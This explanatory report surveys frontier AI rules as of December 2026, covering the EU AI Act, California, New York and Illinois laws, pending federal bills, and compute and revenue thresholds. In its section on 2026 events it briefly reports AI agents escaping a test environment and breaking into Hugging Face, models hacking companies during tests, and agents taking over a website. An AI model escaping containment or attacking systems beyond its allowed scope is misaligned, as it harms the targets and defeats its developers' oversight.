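# What new and proposed government AI policies require of frontier developers

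## Frontier AI rules as they stand in December 2026

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, bills, government orders and voluntary agreements that deal with the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that train them. The European Union included binding rules for these models in its 2024 AI Act. California enacted its own rules in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The United States Congress has not passed a law on the subject. China has regulated public generative AI services of every size since 2023.

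A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. A general model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate other computer programs, while a narrower system might only read X-rays. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so most laws use training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

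Few companies can pay for training on that scale. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that would meet the $500 million yearly revenue test in a federal draft from June. In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI train similar models. Companies like these are the frontier developers, and many laws reserve their heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, usually those above a revenue threshold.

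Lawmakers are concerned about three harms in particular. The first is cyberattack, because a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them, or exploit them by itself. The second is help with biological or chemical weapons, because a model might supply the expertise that an ill-trained person lacks. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot readily stop it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and proposals in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Every American state bill it examined covered weapons and cyberattack, and most covered loss of control. The EU's list also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

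American texts group these dangers under the term "catastrophic risk" and define it with numerical thresholds. The federal FRONTIER Act, in the bill text Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) posted in July, requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as giving help with a weapon that is "not publicly available" help, or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore excludes weapons help that only repeats published information, and separate small thefts that together total a billion dollars. State laws already had the single-incident limit, but the June federal draft did not, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

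### Six kinds of document

How far a rule binds a company depends on the kind of document it is in. Companies must follow a law that is in force, and a public authority can punish those that break it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) in December 2025, but its duties do not begin until January 1, 2027.

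A bill is a proposal that a legislator has formally introduced. It receives a number and goes to a committee, but it has no legal force. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). To become law, a bill must pass both chambers in the same form and then win the president's signature or, after a veto, a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Sponsors may reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it must go through the whole process again.

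Sponsors publish a discussion draft to collect objections before they introduce a bill, as three House members have just done with the SAFE AI Act. The text can change a great deal before it is introduced. On June 4 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

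President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 on frontier AI and national security set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies on how to use powers they already have. It cannot by itself create new fines for private companies, and the next president can cancel it.

Voluntary commitments carry no penalties of their own. The main American one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of all kinds. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with Trump in September. The accord relies largely on internal and external auditors that the companies agree to use.

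These categories describe what a document can do on paper, but a government without a frontier AI law may still have other powers. On June 12, ten days after the voluntary order, the administration used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos and Fable. It lifted the controls around the start of July, after what *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls a standoff. The controls did not rely on a frontier AI statute, but while they lasted they restricted Anthropic more tightly than anything in SB 53.

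### Where each measure stands

The table is current as of early December 2026. For bills, the last column names the authority that would take charge if the bill passed.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Stage | Key date | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Enforcement began August 2, 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
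| California | SB 53 | In force | January 1, 2026 | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services for incident reports |
| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet started | January 1, 2027 | Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted, not yet started | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | State authorities |
| United States | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in House committee; sponsor revising it | Introduced July 23, 2026; summary of revision November 19 | Commerce Department |
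| United States | MONITOR Act | Senate bill | December 3, 2026 | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| United States | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Outline November 19, 2026; draft in early December | Commerce Department, including CAISI |
| United States | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Bill in House committee | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Department of Homeland Security |
| United States | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill; sponsor plans to revive it in the new Congress | Introduced September 2026 | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
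| United States | Executive order on frontier AI and national security | In effect; company participation voluntary | June 2, 2026 | White House and federal agencies |
| United States | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment | Signed September 29, 2026; outside auditors due by December 31 | White House Super Intelligence Force |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force | August 15, 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China |
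| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force | January 22, 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |

Two versions of the FRONTIER Act are in circulation. The House has the July text. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* shows the bill with the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee. Trahan has since rewritten it. In a November 19 release carried by Targeted News Service, she summarized the new version section by section and said the full bill text would follow. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the text had not appeared. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Claims about what "the FRONTIER Act" would do therefore depend on which version the writer means, especially on state law,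 where the two differ most.

The SAFE AI Act is so far the only one of the three broad federal proposals with formal support from both parties. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists the act's sponsors as Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The outline came out on the same day as Trahan's summary, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. The MONITOR Act comes from Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, who announced it on December 3 (Targeted News Service).

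*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER bills. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. MONITOR would require approval before release, SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, and FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

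Two other bills are narrower. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical means to slow or shut down their systems. Lieu is a California Democrat, and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, is a Texas Republican. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends, and in January he becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

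Several other American measures are at earlier stages or have a smaller reach. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act in July, which provides for testing before deployment and voluntary incident reports. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reworking a 2023 bill in September. Michigan and Massachusetts have frontier bills pending. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Tam's *United States*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Baker McKenzie, discusses it alongside the laws of the three larger states.

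In Europe the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left those for frontier models on schedule. ("High-risk" systems are those in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices, whatever the size of the model inside.)

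China has no single AI statute. Its Interim Measures require providers of certain public-facing services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and its Cybersecurity Law has included a general article on AI since January 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers large models as one topic among many, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

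### What moved governments in 2026

An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them, according to CSIS.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted who could use it. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order that would keep models with serious security implications from the public until they were proven safe. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to the Mythos announcement and finds it most visible among senior Trump officials who had spent months dismissing the risk. The order Trump signed in June was much weaker than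 the one Hassett had suggested. Still, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that the intruder was one of its AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), which had escaped a closed test environment. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a mix-up with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

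The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act both came out on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, but the FRONTIER Act was not a response to it, since its core had been public since June 4. The breach did more to build support for a shutdown switch. CSIS, whose analysis runs through June 2026, had judged that the idea lacked significant support. California's governor vetoed a bill containing it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it. By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, favored a kill switch for models that "go rogue," according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

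On September 4 Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) contrasted this news with the Senate still being on its summer recess. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower growth in AI capability, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed.

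Trump responded two days later, calling the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. He nonetheless signed the Accord with six of the companies by the end of the month. In October the White House set up its Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and this week the Force set December 31 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline falls under a voluntary agreement, and AP describes Trump's preferred approach as self-policing.

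The midterm elections of November 3 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The SAFE AI outline, Trahan's rewrite and the MONITOR Act followed within a month of the elections. On November 30, Amodei released his own legislative outline, which included independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models. Casar replied that laws were better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

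Democrats will have large majorities in the new Congress, but not large enough to override a veto on their own. They will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that Trump vetoed would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than Democrats have. Democrats disagree about which proposal to back, and AP found no consensus in Congress on what a final bill should contain.

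California has fewer obstacles. In November Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended that the state take powers to order emergency shutdowns and to limit how much computing power a company gives to AI systems that do AI research. The legislature returns on December 7 with Democrats holding more than two-thirds of both houses, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, though he has not mentioned the computing limit. The difficulty is timing. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which supports the plan, points out that a bill passed in the ordinary way next year would take effect only in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect the day the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds vote. Bills passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session closed.

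## Which models and companies the rules cover

Lawmakers have used four tests to determine whether a rule applies to a developer: the compute used to train a model, the company's revenue, the cost of the training, and what the model can do. Most laws combine two of these. They usually use compute to identify the models covered, then revenue to identify the developers with heavier duties.

| Measure | Test for the model | Test for the company |
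|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | None |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10^26 operations | "Large": revenue above $500 million a year |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | More than 10^26 operations | Any frontier developer: revenue above $50 million. "Large": above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than 10^26 operations | "Large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
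| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Capability thresholds that the Commerce Department would set | None announced |

A compute threshold of 10^26 operations has become the American default, and South Korea uses it too, but the criteria for which companies are covered keep changing. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the increase in SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The committee had added the $100 million threshold only about two months earlier, in July 2025, to avoid overburdening startups.

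State laws use revenue only to separate large frontier developers from the rest. The June federal draft went further and exempted every company with revenue of $50 million or less, as FPF noted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dropped that exemption in July. It defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. The higher tiers depend on AI spending as well as revenue, and the bill includes affiliates' figures, so a company could not avoid those tiers by moving its lab into a subsidiary. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, argued in Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement that tying coverage to research spending would let smaller innovators get on with their work.

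These figures are from July, and Trahan is rewriting the bill. The changes that Lau and colleagues list concern state law, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors.

The SAFE and MONITOR proposals are too new to have settled thresholds. In announcing the SAFE outline, Rep. Sara Jacobs promised requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence" but gave no number to define the term. The draft text followed only on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The threshold will matter most in MONITOR, because a company above it would need government approval to release a model.

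### From parameters to operations and dollars

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, using the formula C = 6ND. C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model learns from.

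The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only part of the network to process each token.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

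C = 6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25

The result is more than twice the EU's line and about a quarter of the American one. A larger model with a trillion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens exceeds both:

C = 6 × 10^12 × (3×10^13) = 1.8×10^26

To convert operations into dollars, suppose for illustration that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44×10^18 per hour, and rents for $2 an hour. The smaller model then needs about 17 million chip-hours, or $33 million, and the larger one needs 125 million chip-hours, or $250 million. These figures cover only chip rent, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

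At those prices $100 million buys 7.2×10^25 operations, so the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold falls between the European and American ones. Because the dollar threshold is fixed, it would cover fewer models of a given size as computing gets cheaper. If chips became three times as fast for the same rent, the larger model would cost about $83 million to train and the bill would no longer cover it, though it would be just as capable.

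### How revenue changes a company's duties

Suppose a company has trained the larger model and has spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years. Its revenue has been steady, and last year all of it came from this model. In the table, "basic duties" are publishing a report with each new model and reporting safety incidents. "Large-developer duties" also include publishing a safety framework and, in the two federal texts, outside audits.

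| Yearly revenue | California SB 53 | June federal draft | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Basic duties | None | Basic duties | Not covered |
| $200 million | Basic duties | Basic duties | Large-developer duties | Not covered |
| $800 million | Large-developer duties | Large-developer duties | Large-developer duties | Covered |

The switch to spending changes the result for the company in the middle row. With $200 million in annual revenue, it is small in California but large under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill requires only $50 million of revenue over three years once spending is high enough. Conversely, if the company with $800 million in revenue had spent $900 million on AI instead of $2 billion, it would fall to the FRONTIER Act's basic tier but remain a large developer in California.

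The "very large" tier covers companies that average at least about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending a year. These companies must undergo continuing assessment by a licensed independent auditor. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that each tier also carries all the duties of the tiers below it.

European rules would treat the company the same way in all three rows because they don't consider revenue when classifying models. They would also cover the smaller model, which would fall outside every American measure in the table regardless of its developer's revenue.

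### Rebutting the EU presumption

The legal test in the EU's AI Act is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them, but its developer can contest that presumption.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. With the notice, the developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. A developer could reasonably make this argument for a model that used a lot of compute but performed far below the leading models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

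The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many businesses and people use it. A developer must wait at least six months after designation before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

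### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, often to a narrower purpose. Thousands of companies fine-tune models they did not build, and few could meet a frontier developer's duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model therefore generally becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the larger model above, a third is 6×10^25 operations, or $83 million at the illustrative prices. If the company cannot find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the guidelines instead use a third of the threshold for such models, about 3.3×10^24 operations.

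The FRONTIER Act has no such fraction. It counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and it can now take up a large part of a developer's budget. If the developer of the smaller model used another 8×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.04×10^26, above the American threshold.

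The wording is less clear when two companies are involved. Suppose a startup downloads the larger model and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. The finished model took more than 10^26 operations to make, so a literal reader could call the startup a frontier developer. The startup would answer that it did not train a model with that much compute. The bill directs a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to define which modifications are "substantial", but that definition would govern the size of a change and would not necessarily settle whether the original developer's compute counts toward the startup's total.

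### Open weights and models kept inside the company

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model is classed as a systemic risk. California's definitions make no exception for open-weight models.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment includes letting others copy and modify a model. The Act also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification when the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that first sold access to a model through its own servers and later published the weights would need a second model report.

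The AI Kill Switch Act fits open models poorly. Its company test depends on revenue from offering the system, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them. A cloud company that made $500 million by running the same weights could meet the test, but it could shut down only its own copies.

Unreleased models are harder to regulate because most product regulation applies only once there is a product. They can still do damage, as when an OpenAI agent using an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face in July. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to third parties, and Broadband Breakfast asked whether it would apply to an incident like that one.

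California requires large developers to address internal use in their safety frameworks and to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk it creates. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing. The June federal draft was similar. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes frameworks that would govern both internal and external deployment. The July bill requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and to report catastrophic risk from that use. The public model report is due only on deployment, so a model used only internally would not need one.

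European law is ambiguous about whether it covers models that a developer uses internally but hasn't released. The duties attach to models placed on the EU market, and the Act's preamble excludes models still in research and development before their release. But the same passage says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If a lab kept a model unreleased for a year while using it to write its successor's code, the exclusion suggests that the duties wouldn't apply, while the statement about systemic-risk models suggests that they would. The notification duty starts early, as soon as the developer knows that the model will cross the systemic-risk threshold.

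### Does compute track danger?

Compute is useful in law only to the extent that it predicts what a model can do, because the number of operations does not itself harm anyone. Critics point to several ways this prediction fails.

As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a developer could match the larger model after one year with 9×10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. After five years, it would take 5.6×10^24 operations, which is also under the European threshold, so neither threshold would cover an equally dangerous model.

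Distillation is a faster way to get the same result. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student learns much of the teacher's skill. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2×10^24 operations, well below both thresholds. The EU AI Act closes part of this gap, because its preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generated a trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that would add 2×10^24 operations. The total would still be only 3.2×10^24, because the teacher's own training isn't counted.

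A model's training total does not include the computing it does after training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they can write more of them. At two operations per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer from the smaller model takes about 4×10^14 operations, and a million tokens of reasoning takes a thousand times as many. The same model can therefore be much more capable for a customer who pays for more computing, with no change in its legal status.

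Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this and defend a more modest use of them. LawAI, a legal research group, called compute an excellent initial filter in comments to a California working group whose recommendations fed into SB 53. It recommended adding other tools, such as exemptions and tiered duties, and singled out capability evaluations as a promising complement. It said a good definition should track risk, resist circumvention, be clear and be flexible. Compute does well on clarity because a company can calculate it in advance and an official can check it against chip and electricity records, without the two having to agree on what the model can do.

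That argument seems right for duties that must begin before anyone can test a model. It is weaker as a defense of using compute alone, particularly with a threshold of 10^26 operations, because a distilled or more efficient model can be dangerous but exempt. The EU's combination is better designed because the Commission can also apply the rules to models below its compute threshold. How well this works depends on whether officials identify the dangerous models in time.

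### Small companies and missing measurements

Revenue tests have a different weakness, since a company's income is a poor guide to what it has built. A lab could raise several billion dollars, spend $1.5 billion a year on AI research and sell nothing. If it trained the larger model, California would give it only the basic duties, and the June federal draft would have given it none. The FRONTIER Act has a spending test but also requires more than $50 million of revenue, so the lab would stay in the basic tier, where a company that never deploys its model has no model report to publish.

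Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposed rule, which would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Because either condition is enough, the rule would cover a wealthy lab whose revenue is below the threshold, but not an ordinary startup, which has neither the income nor the budget.

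The argument for revenue tests is that safety frameworks and audits cost money, and that a company with a few dozen staff might give up a useful project to avoid them. This is a fair point about small startups, but a weaker one about a company that can pay $250 million to train one model.

A capability test would avoid these proxies by covering models based on what they can do. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act takes this approach. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would consult developers, academics and security experts, then designate models whose capabilities pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The government's voluntary testing program also uses a capability threshold, but that threshold is classified.

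A law that covers only models with dangerous capabilities is hard to apply because someone has to test a model first, and the duty to allow tests may itself depend on the law applying. Good tests for some dangers may not exist yet. A model may also do poorly on a test because the testers did not try hard enough, or because nobody had yet connected it to the right tools. Officials can use compute to choose which models to examine first, so that the duty to allow tests does not depend on earlier test results, and then use the results to decide which models keep the heavier duties.

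### Who can move the lines

All of these thresholds will become outdated, and the measures differ in who may change them. The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The AI Act requires the Commission to respond to better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

California lawmakers considered giving the attorney general a similar power but then removed the provision. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature each year, beginning in 2027. The June federal draft similarly called for yearly recommendations from the director of CAISI by 2028. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also uses 10^26. It would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved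 it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review its thresholds at least every two years, with the power to raise them but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware brings more companies over a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms let a dangerous model stay under the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. To lower it, the Under Secretary would need Congress to act.

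## Published safety frameworks and model reports

The most common duty in frontier AI law is to write and publish safety documents. A large developer writes a safety framework, its plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, it publishes a model report summarizing its tests and how it applied the plan. Some companies did this before any law required it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. California's legislators acknowledged the practice in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). They also found that some developers' reports were not consistent or sufficient, and they made publication compulsory.

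### What a framework must contain

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" a framework and to publish it on its website. The document must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has them
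- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
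- managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers

The company decides what to write under each heading. One developer could set its biological threshold at a model that helps a graduate student reproduce a known pathogen, while another could set it at a model that helps an expert design a new one. Both would satisfy the law's requirement to describe a threshold, but the second could release, without extra safeguards, a model that the first would have to restrict.

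A company must follow the safety framework it publishes. A developer that promises two rounds of outside testing and runs only one has broken state law, even if the model harms nobody. The New York and Illinois statutes impose the same duty and make a breach of the framework punishable by a fine. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A company that promised only "appropriate" outside testing could run one round and argue that it had complied.

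Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for it. A company could therefore raise a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and publish its reasons four weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the published version bound the company until it posted a replacement, but the statute has no explicit rule on this.

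### What comes out with a new model

Developers must publish a model report by the time they release a new model or a substantially modified version of one. Under SB 53, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must list its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns dangerous abilities, so a well-funded lab with little revenue could meet the requirement with a page of product information.

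Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks for that model. A developer can put all of this in the "system card" or "model card" it already publishes instead of a separate document.

SB 53 also bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

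Developers may redact the published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers make these judgments themselves, and SB 53 does not require them to send the full framework to a state office.

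### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's law originally differed more from California's. Governor Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and follows SB 53 almost word for word on frameworks, model reports and redactions. The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, officially titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same ten topics.

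| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how it "handles" each topic | How the company "approaches" each topic |
| Risk summaries in model reports | No set format | No set format | Machine-readable |
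| Internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly | Developer sets the schedule and notifies the state | State must agree | State must agree |
| Ownership and contact statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year, starting in 2027 |
| New publication duties by regulation | No | Yes | No |

The words "in detail" could make New York's requirement the hardest to meet with general language. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, including rules that require companies to send it their frameworks, a power SB 53 doesn't give California officials.

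Illinois's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act sets no separate start date for model reports, so they appear to be due from 2027. During that first year, large developers would be summarizing assessments made under frameworks that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little in practice, since California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

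The ownership statements are new to this area of law. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed one. A privately held company must name everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of it at any time in the past five years. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

Law firms disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first description fits frameworks and model reports better, since a company could write one framework detailed enough for New York and use it in all three states. The states differ more in the related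 filings they require, and only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit.

### Two levels of duty in Europe

The EU AI Act covers many more companies than the American laws, because its lightest duties apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts the threshold at about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American one. Providers above it must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give separate information to companies that build products on their models, and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, which is the only one of these documents that has to be public.

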